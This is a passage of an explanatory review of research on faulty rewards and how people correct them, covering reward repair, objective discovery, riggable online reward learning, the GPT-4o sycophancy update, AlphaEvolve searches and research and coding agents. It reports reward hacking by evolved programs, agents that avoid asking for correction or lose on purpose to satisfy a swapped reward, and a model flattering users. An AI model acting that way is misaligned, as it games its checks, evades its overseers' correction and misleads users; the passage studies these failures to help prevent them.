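Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate the repair with a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It keeps the reward that a person wrote and learns a correction g to add to it:

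repaired reward = original reward + g.

One example of a faulty reward is average speed in a traffic simulation, which could lead cars to block highway on-ramps. This reward leaves out the delay to drivers stuck on the ramps.

Each round trains a policy on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as simple rules or a system already in use. The reference policy doesn't have to be very good. If every run blocked the ramp, a person comparing two runs couldn't object to the blocking by choosing one over the other.

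Suppose one run blocks the ramp and scores 30, while another keeps it open and scores 25. The method converts scores into probabilities the same way Active-MoSH does, so it estimates the probability that a person prefers the open ramp at about 0.007.

If the person prefers the open run, the program can subtract 10 from the blocked run's reward or add 10 to the open run's. Either change raises the predicted probability of that preference to 0.993. But adding 10 to the open run would leave the blocked run at 30, ahead of many acceptable runs that nobody has compared with it.

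The program therefore favours subtraction. It chooses g to minimise the sum of three quantities:

- The ordinary error in predicting which runs people prefer.
- λ₁ times the average of g² for both runs, over the pairs that the original reward ranked correctly.
- λ₂ times the average of g² for the preferred run, over the pairs that it ranked wrongly.

Under the last rule, adding 10 to the preferred run adds a penalty of 100λ₂, while subtracting 10 from the other adds none. The second rule discourages changes where the original reward matched the person's preference. Both rules rely on the assumption that the reward mostly errs by scoring bad behaviour too highly. The program gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ so that it can still learn if this assumption is wrong.

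On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method consistently matched or beat both learning a reward from scratch and other ways of modifying the original one, with substantially fewer preferences. But a formula generated those preferences from the true reward, whereas a person would have to notice the ramp. The correction can also depend only on information in the simulation. The theoretical guarantee requires a known list of the features that determine the true value, so it wouldn't cover a missing feature like the one in the coffee-carrying robot example.

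### Finding out what the reward pays for

A reward is easier to correct when developers know what it encourages. They can read the terms of a hand-written reward, but a reward model is a neural network that returns a single number. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) describes Obj-Disco, a method that approximates this number with a short weighted list of objectives in plain language.

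It works from copies of the language model saved at different points during training:

1. Each copy answers the same prompts, which shows how the replies changed.
2. The program finds prompts on which its current list of objectives predicts the reward badly. A language model reads the replies to those prompts and proposes objectives that might explain the difference.
3. The program selects the proposal that most reduces the squared error between the real and predicted rewards.
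4. Several language models score replies using only the objective's description, to check that it is clear enough to apply. The program also checks that the scores follow a predictable trend during training.
5. If the objective passes, it joins the list, and the program looks for another to explain what remains.

Suppose two equally specific replies receive rewards of 0.8 and 0.5. An objective about specific advice can't explain the gap, so the program searches for other objectives. If higher-reward replies are usually longer, it may add length to the list.

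To test a list, Chen and colleagues trained a new model on the listed objectives and measured how much of the original reward it earned. The new model consistently earned more than 90 per cent as much as the model trained on the original reward. That is a good fit, though a harmful objective with a small weight might barely affect the figure.

The Obj-Disco case study examined a reward model intended to make conversations more helpful. In one trial, Obj-Disco gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear practical advice, 0.27 to longer responses and 0.08 to "permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". According to a language-model judge, it found at least one misaligned objective in 58.8 per cent of 34 trials. When the program had to choose from a fixed list of 15 objectives, the figure was 44.1 per cent. Asking a language model to propose objectives from a random sample found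 none.

A single run can therefore easily miss the problem. The trend check may also reject some objectives, because the four curves Chen and colleagues used all describe growth that is steady or levels off. A behaviour that appears early and later disappears might not fit any of them.

People also found the evidence hard to interpret. In a user study, participants saw example replies from different stages of training and had to pick which of four objectives the examples illustrated. They were right 39.9 per cent of the time with examples chosen by Obj-Disco and 25.5 per cent with random examples, about the same as guessing. A developer would also see the objective's description, but the results suggest that many would struggle to check it against the examples.

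Obj-Disco is better suited to finding unwanted incentives than omitted criteria. Discussing crime appears on the list because the reward model rewards it. If the affordability of advice didn't affect the reward, cost probably wouldn't appear on the list, and the developer would have to notice the omission. The method also analyses a training run after it has finished, so it can inform the next run but not correct that one. Chen and colleagues suggest a real-time version as future work.

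### When an agent can influence what it learns

Correcting a model's reward during training can give the model an incentive to influence the correction. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that learns its reward function while acting and is scored by whichever reward function it ends up with. Such an agent may score higher by influencing what it learns, so that it ends up with a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

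They use the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. Becoming a banker earns 10 if "banker" is the answer, and becoming a doctor earns 1 if "doctor" is. The result depends on what the parents would say:

| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Neither choice changes the answer | Uninfluenceable |
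| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | The answer can change, but the odds stay at 50–50 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say banker and the father doctor, and the child knows this | The child can choose the answer | Riggable |

Learning is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's experience merely provides evidence about those facts. If μ is a possible world, R a reward function and h the agent's history of actions and observations, then

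P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The agent can choose which evidence to collect but can't change P(R | μ), the link between the world and the right reward.

Learning is unriggable if no policy changes the average reward function the agent expects to end up with. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it earns a point when its opponent wins. The chance that it is rewarded for a white win remains one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by making the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

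Riggable learning can make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by one point, whether the child becomes a banker or a doctor. The child still asks her, because the choice of parent determines the career, and 10 − 1 = 9 is better than the 1 available after asking the father.

An agent may also avoid a correction. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' simulations, both parents would say "doctor" if the agent asked which career to pursue, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Until the agent asks, it gives equal weight to the two careers, so it can take the banker's money without asking for an apparent reward of 10 ÷ 2 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking would earn it less than 1. The agent learned not to ask, and its true reward was −0.1.

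A developer who would change the reward after seeing a problem is in the same position as the parents. But the argument depends on the agent being able to predict how its actions will affect the lesson and benefiting from the result. If training scores each reply with the current reward model and gives no credit for changing later versions, it doesn't directly create an incentive to influence them. The concern is greater for an agent that keeps learning over a long task and can affect which questions its supervisor asks.

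Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on a counterfactual. They imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written down and put in an envelope in an hour's time if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can put its own message in the envelope, but that won't change what the person would have written.

Preventing an agent from rigging its reward also rules out corrections prompted by the agent's behaviour. But Christiano and colleagues' online comparisons helped because they covered play that hadn't existed at the start. Armstrong and colleagues accept that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and that avoiding this requires settling a great deal in advance. The students in Bond and colleagues' study could not list their own objectives in advance, so it seems better to allow corrections and limit the agent's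 influence over them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Feedback can push training in the wrong direction even if no agent is trying to influence it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

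OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

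Changes to a reward can pass separate tests and still fail together. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and an agreeable one scores 0.5. Two new signals, each added with a weight of 0.4, both give the candid reply 0.5 and the agreeable one 0.8. With either new signal alone, the candid reply has the higher total, 0.90 to 0.82. With both, the agreeable reply does, 1.14 to 1.10.

| Signals in use | Candid reply | Agreeable reply |
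|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Main signal and one new signal | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Main signal and both new signals | 1.10 | 1.14 |

A developer who tested either new signal alone would see the candid reply win, but training with both would favour the agreeable one.

OpenAI's evaluations before the release generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the model. The A/B test wasn't fully independent of the training, because OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, and OpenAI had just started training on those ratings with this update.

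Expert testers, who talk to each model before its release, were less positive. Some said the updated model's behaviour felt "slightly" off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release evaluations measured it. The company had to decide whether a few subjective impressions justified holding back an update with good results. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

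The testers detected a fault that the measured objectives did not capture, though they could not name it. OpenAI's process let them object, but gave their objections too little weight against numbers that looked good.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day, but it still had to fix the reward.

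OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. A user can rate a reply immediately but may not learn for weeks whether the advice was good. OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight in its feedback. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers test some models early, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.

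OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* later claimed significant progress in reducing sycophancy. According to OpenAI's own measurements, quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the main GPT-5 model did nearly three times better than GPT-4o on a fixed set of test messages, and in early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying ones. *GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the improvement but warns that training against obvious flattery could eventually produce a subtler kind that people don't notice. Scores on the new measure would then improve even though the problem remained.

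In its account of the failed update, OpenAI also mentioned emotional reliance, which it was researching but didn't yet test for before releases. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a new set of tests for emotional reliance, introduced with an update in October 2025. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on that update, and reported that responses falling short of the behaviour it wanted had dropped by 65 to 80 per cent.

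## Steering language-model search and research agents

OpenAI recognised the sycophancy in GPT-4o only after releasing it. By contrast, someone using a language model to search for better programs can notice a fault in the score within hours, correct it and restart the search. They often wrote the score themselves and want the result for their own work, so they don't need anyone else to report the problem.

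### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind developed, uses language models to improve a piece of Python code. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, describe the three things a user has to supply:

- A problem statement in ordinary language, which becomes part of the model's prompt.
- An initial program, usually a naive solution.
- An evaluation function, which runs on every candidate and returns its scores on measures the user has chosen. AlphaEvolve can't modify this function.

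Liang, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *EvoMaestro* that systems of this kind keep a population of programs and usually favour those with higher scores, as the school lunch planner did with menus. The planner made its changes at random, but in these systems a language model reads a program chosen as a parent and proposes an edit, or combines ideas from several parents. The model makes each edit for a reason that it can describe in words.

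People have asked AlphaEvolve to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, in a space with many dimensions. Experienced users at Google found that the search did better if they asked for a program that spends a fixed time improving a set of positions, instead of the more obvious list of positions, so that AlphaEvolve could improve the positions and the search method together. Most users wouldn't know this, so Google DeepMind added an assistant that drafts all three items from a short description. Users can test the draft before they start a run that may take days.

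Bäuerle and colleagues gave 11 academic mathematicians access to the system for three months. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments on their own research problems and published several papers from this work. Bäuerle's team interviewed them, read their messages to the developers and logged the experiments. The study had no control group, so it shows how experts correct a search but not how much their corrections improved the results. The participants had no strict limits on computing and could ask the developers for help, so their habits may not be typical.

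### What people look at during a long search

A single run can produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. On the first day, the mathematicians checked several times that the experiment was still running. After that, they checked about once a day or less. They used the curve of the best score to distinguish real progress from luck or rounding error. They also looked at the objects the programs had constructed, such as a set of points, and at pictures of them. Few mathematicians needed to read much code to see that a construction was wrong.

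The participants also cared about things the score left out. One let a run continue to see whether simpler solutions would appear. Another had a good result but couldn't tell if it was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". Mathematicians often want an idea they can use on other problems, and a program can score well without containing one. The participants therefore examined candidates themselves instead of trying to write a formula for insight.

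Finding the right candidates to examine is hard even in a small run. Liang and colleagues interviewed eight engineers and graduate students as they explored a run of 50 programs in the web interface of ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The interviewees felt overwhelmed and couldn't find what they wanted most, the idea behind each program. The interface included short descriptions of the edits, but the descriptions were easy to miss.

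Liang and colleagues then built EvoMaestro, an interface that displays those descriptions prominently, summarises the strategies tried so far and groups programs that use similar reasoning. By default, it also flags any program that scores at least 15 per cent higher than its parent. This rule would not flag a much simpler program with the same score as its parent, but users can replace the rule.

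In a test with 12 people, three of whom had been among the eight interviewees, each participant spent 25 minutes with each interface:

| Participants' ratings | EvoMaestro | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding (mean, out of 7) | 6.20 | 4.65 |
| Usability (mean, out of 7) | 6.31 | 4.61 |
| Mental workload (median, lower is better) | 3.08 | 4.25 |

These results are participants' ratings, and Liang and colleagues state that the comparison did not evaluate the quality of the final programs. Participants did not rate their success at the tasks significantly higher with EvoMaestro. The ratings also don't measure whether participants understood the programs correctly. Participants' favourite feature was a chatbot that explains code, and Liang and colleagues warn that its explanations may be plausible but wrong. Someone who believed a wrong explanation would probably still report understanding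 the program.

One task was to spot weaknesses in the evaluation, which is close to looking for criteria it omits. A count of the weaknesses people found using each interface would have been more informative here than the ratings.

### Closing loopholes and reshaping the score

Reward hacking was common in the AlphaEvolve experiments. One program created a new type of list and redefined "length" for it. Others got high scores by returning an unexpected type of value to the evaluation function. A participant reported that when a run seemed to be doing well, the cause was often reward hacking.

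The usual remedy was to close the loophole in the evaluation function and rerun the experiment. A separate language model also checked the setup for known kinds of hack before a run. Participants found this helpful, but new hacks still appeared during the search, and Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that they have limited evidence that such tools work. The study also covers only hacks that somebody noticed.

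Other changes to the score were meant to give the search more guidance. One mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes (the higher-dimensional equivalent of planes) as possible. The search quickly found the easy solutions and then stalled, because the score didn't show whether a failed attempt was close to succeeding. The mathematician asked about giving partial credit, and a member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for missed edges.

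Suppose the score to minimise is the number of hyperplanes plus a penalty multiplied by the share of edges missed. With invented figures, the size of the penalty has this effect:

| Hyperplanes | Edges missed | Score with a penalty of 5 | Score with a penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 10% | 5.50 | 10.00 |
| 5 | 4% | 5.20 | 7.00 |
| 5 | 1% | 5.05 | 5.50 |

Under either penalty, an arrangement that misses 4 per cent of the edges now scores better than one that misses 10 per cent. Every incomplete arrangement still beats the valid one under the low penalty, but only the arrangement that misses 1 per cent does so under the high penalty. That arrangement is still the wrong winner, since the mathematician had pointed out that slicing 99 per cent of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. Some participants therefore used a second measure as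 a check, such as the best score with no violations, so that the search could pass through incomplete arrangements without anyone accepting one as the answer.

Changing the score can also damage it. One participant found that asking the assistant to update one function sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code. A person who adds a criterion this way should check that the earlier ones are still there.

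Some problems provide almost no score to reshape. *SailSearch* (Verma, Sarpatwar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a researcher at IBM worked with two AI agents on Market Split, a puzzle that asks for a list of zeros and ones satisfying several equations exactly. A test could run for hours without finding a solution or indicating what to try next.

The same puzzle can be written in many equivalent forms, called bases, and some are far easier to search than others. One of the agents favoured the bases whose candidate solutions came closest to satisfying the equations, which seemed a sensible measure of progress. The program then got stuck on a single basis, making more than five million checks without finding a solution. The agent switched to giving every basis the same amount of search and used closeness only to break ties.

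### Restarting a run or redirecting it

The AlphaEvolve participants often launched an exploratory experiment, watched it develop, and then restarted it in modified form. One participant, whom Bäuerle and colleagues present as representative, ran a series of short experiments on a problem before committing to runs of several days.

Restarting wastes some computing, but it helps when the score was wrong, because a population that has spent two days exploiting a loophole may contain little of value once the loophole is closed. A fresh run avoids starting from those programs, unless the user chooses to carry some over. The main drawback for the mathematicians was keeping track of dozens of nearly identical experiments. One mathematician had to open each experiment to remember how it differed from the others.

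EvoMaestro lets people intervene while the search continues. They can:

- Suggest a change to a particular program, in ordinary language.
- Merge two programs by asking the language model to combine their ideas.
- Ban a program, so that the search no longer uses it as a parent.
- Change the pace by letting the search run freely, pausing it between generations or producing one program at a time.

None of these interventions changes the evaluation function. If an expert dislikes convoluted programs, they can ban one, but the search will still favour high scores and may produce another from a different parent. Like Dantzig's caps on bouillon cubes and bran, a ban removes one example of the problem. The expert can also ask for simplicity directly in a suggestion, but the request applies only to the program created from that suggestion.

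These interventions are better suited to an expert who knows how to raise the existing score. In a seven-day demonstration, a doctoral student in theoretical computer science spent about 16 hours using EvoMaestro to improve a program that routes traffic in a large computing cluster. After the search had automatically produced 92 programs, he noticed that the leading ones ran for at most 20 seconds, although the rules allowed 50. He suggested that the best program keep searching until just before the limit, and its score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. He then merged this line of work with a program that used a complementary method, which raised the score to 45,000.

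By the end of the week, the search had generated more than 200 programs, and the best scored 45,800. The student was a co-author of the paper, and without an unsteered run for comparison, nobody knows what the automatic search would have achieved alone. Liang and colleagues use the demonstration only to illustrate how someone might steer. The early gains look like direct results of his suggestions, but they came from making better use of a known time limit, not from adding a missing criterion.

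### What people tell research agents

The record of the IBM project documents a researcher's requests over a much longer collaboration with two agents. The worker agent wrote code and ran experiments. The ideator agent read the literature and questioned the worker's conclusions from a separate conversation. The researcher carried messages between them and could change the goals or ask for more tests. Besides Market Split, they worked on generating small networks in which existing programs struggle to find the largest set of points with no two connected.

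Verma and colleagues went through 264 messages sent through the human's account. After they removed status checks and messages that merely relayed an agent's text, 156 remained:

| Main subject | Messages |
|---|---|
| Evidence, such as acceptance criteria and fair tests | 49 |
| Objectives and scope | 19 |
| Interpretation of results and research procedure | 14 |
| Computing budgets and control of runs | 14 |
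| Methods and design constraints | 6 |
| Questions without a direction | 6 |
| Approval of an agent's proposal | 5 |
| Documents and handoffs | 28 |
| Access and technical operations | 15 |

The first four categories account for 96 messages, which is 62 per cent of the total, or 85 per cent if we leave out the paperwork and technical operations. So the researcher sent far more messages about what the agents should achieve and what would count as success than about how to do the work.

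Many of these corrections in effect changed the measured objective. For the networks, the human required each one to resist both CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program, and local search, which improves a solution through small changes. This ruled out one promising candidate, which CPLEX solved in 42.5 seconds. The fairness of the tests also mattered, because in some early experiments 24 solver runs shared 16 processor cores, which could make a network look harder to solve than it was.

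The published networks met the human's standard. In 154 eight-hour runs, no general-purpose program found the best solution to any of the nine networks. But an agent auditing the work found that a program able to recognise the equations behind the networks can solve each one in under 0.08 seconds. Verma and colleagues report this and think the contrast makes the networks useful for research. Someone who wanted networks that were hard for every method would have needed to add another requirement.

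Verma and colleagues recognise that the number of messages on a subject is a poor measure of its importance. Only six messages contained proposals for methods or design constraints, and one of these was a question about whether a slow technique for improving the Market Split bases was worth the time it took. In response, the worker developed a schedule that mixed the technique with searching. Of the four components that Verma and colleagues tested, removing this technique reduced the average number of solved puzzles the most, from 131.6 to 127.2 out of 156.

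One author classified the messages, all of which came from one researcher's work on two projects. Verma and colleagues say the study can't establish that human guidance caused the results. The agents might have made some of the same corrections by themselves with more time.

### A short conversation after 50 experiments

Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* compares an agent working alone with the same model under human steering. Prolific's business includes selling access to people who give feedback on AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

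The agent, Claude Opus 4.7, had to find a better way to fine-tune a small language model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. It used autoresearch, an open-source loop by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In each experiment, the agent changed the training script, trained the model for about ten minutes and measured how often the model agreed with the preferences in a separate set of pairs. It then kept or discarded the change.

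Forty-five of the 50 planned experiments ran. An untrained model scores 0.500 on this measure by construction. The agent's final recipe scored 0.492, and it couldn't reproduce an earlier result of 0.508. The agent listed LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, as an option worth exploring but never tried it.

A researcher then opened a conversation with the same model, showed it the results and asked it to review them and propose something new. The model suggested LoRA and training only on pairs with a clear difference in quality. That recipe scored 0.628, and a version with a larger LoRA component scored 0.648. The researcher spent about five minutes on this.

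Prolific retrained the four recipes at full length and asked 305 people to compare the models' replies without knowing which model had written each reply. They made 1,507 comparisons.

| Recipe | Automatic measure | Wins against the untrained model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A: default settings | 0.464 | 52.7% (44.2–61.0) |
| B: best from the loop | 0.492 | 52.1% (43.2–60.8) |
| C: first from the conversation | 0.628 | 66.4% (57.6–74.2) |
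| D: second from the conversation | 0.648 | 59.7% (50.9–67.9) |

People clearly preferred the models from the conversation to the untrained one, but showed no clear preference for the models from the loop. The two stages differed in more than steering, though. In the conversation, the model started with the results of all the earlier experiments. It also worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and didn't have to make one change at a time and immediately keep or discard it. The first recipe also combined two new ideas, so the comparison can't show which helped.

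Prolific acknowledges that this was one case study, not a controlled experiment. The study also didn't test which parts of the researcher's request mattered. The request contained no technical advice, so a program that sent the same message every 20 experiments might have worked just as well. A fairer test would include these automated messages as a condition and repeat every condition several times.

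The human steering also left the objective unchanged. It helped the agent find recipes that scored better on the existing measure, much like the doctoral student's advice about running time. The people who judged the replies, however, applied other criteria, and some complained that replies were too long or sounded robotic. Prolific suggests that the automatic measure might miss these problems because GPT-4 had produced the preferences behind it, and earlier research had found that language-model judges favour long and heavily formatted answers.

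The evidence for that explanation is weak. Recipe D has the highest automatic score, while C ranks first when all the human comparisons are combined. When people compared the two directly, D won 52.1 per cent of the time, which is too close to show which one people preferred. Prolific also reports a strong rank correlation of 0.80 between the automatic score and people's preferences, but with only four recipes, a random ordering would produce a correlation at least that high one time in six. No one gave the complaints to the agent, so the study doesn't test whether it could have corrected the problem.

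### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can check for omitted criteria more concretely, because project maintainers already decide which changes to accept. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares those decisions with a common benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The benchmark contains 500 real problems from open-source projects and uses automatic tests to check each solution.

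Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) by five AI models. METR counted every solution that failed the tests as rejected. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, without being told which solutions came from people. They accepted only 68 per cent of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent. A model with an acceptance rate of 34 per cent would get an adjusted score of 50 per cent.

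After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. About half of the AI solutions that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge. An earlier METR comparison was much smaller, with 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the solutions. But its tasks were harder, and the human solutions changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the newer comparison.

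The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting code that had passed:

- It was poor code, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards.
- It solved the problem but broke something else.
- It didn't properly solve the problem.

Only the first is clearly an omitted criterion. The second could be an omitted criterion or a failure of measurement, depending on what the tests were meant to cover. The third is a failure of measurement, because the tests were supposed to detect whether a solution worked. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style. Better tests could therefore remove part of the gap, but maintainers would still have to judge whether they wanted to maintain the code.

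Test scores can rise without a similar rise in the share of solutions that maintainers accept. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its solutions. Many of the failures were now due to code quality rather than failed tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the next model in the comparison, improved mainly on code quality, so developers can evidently make progress on it. METR found only weak evidence that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores.

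The results probably don't show the best these models could do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the code. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which made the standard easier for the AI solutions to meet.

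The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human solutions, even though they thought the average one was 90 per cent of the way to being acceptable. This is a reason for caution about learning code quality from reviews. An agent that learned from one maintainer's decisions might pick up that person's taste along with the project's standards.

### When people interrupt a coding agent

People who use a coding agent can interrupt it while it works instead of waiting to comment on finished code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users interrupted in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent, where a turn is the work the agent does after one message. Experienced users also let the agent act without asking permission for each step in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for newer users.

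Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A new user who approves every action has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but a user who has stopped approving each step will also have more mistakes left to interrupt, and the figures don't include mistakes that nobody noticed.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason people stepped in, at 32 per cent, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 5 per cent were to change the requirements. If that last share is the same for new and experienced users, new users interrupt to change requirements in about one turn in 400, and experienced users in about one in 220.

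People probably think of missing requirements more often than they interrupt an agent to add them. Anthropic counts only interruptions, but people can also wait for the agent to finish and put the new requirement in their next message. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so waiting usually wastes little time. It wastes more in the longest turns. The 99.9th-percentile turn lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Some of the "missing context" could also be criteria that the user had forgotten to mention. Claude classified the reasons for interruptions, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

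The agent can also ask people what they want. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to request clarification more often than people interrupted it. Of the times it stopped itself, 35 per cent were to offer a choice between approaches. Seeing the options can help people notice a preference they hadn't stated, as a candidate timetable does for clients of optimisation experts. But the agent has to recognise that the approaches differ in a way the person might care about.

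People already concentrate on the larger decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it. This division of labour resembles the one in the IBM project. It saves effort, but a criterion such as readable code may depend on the smaller decisions that users leave to the agent.

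Knowing the subject seems to help people correct an agent. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached a verified success 4 per cent of the time and experts 15 per cent. Novices gave up without any code in 19 per cent of troubled sessions, and everyone else in 5 to 7 per cent. The useful expertise was knowledge of the task, such as an accountant's knowledge of exactly which rules a script must enforce. In sessions that produced code, people in other occupations succeeded nearly as often as software engineers.

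These comparisons adjust for differences in the type and value of the work, but they don't prove that expertise caused the success. Claude rated each person's expertise from the conversation, partly by whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. A session that went badly could therefore make its user look less expert. A "verified success" could also be based on passing tests or saved code, and METR's maintainers rejected about half of the code that had passed its tests.
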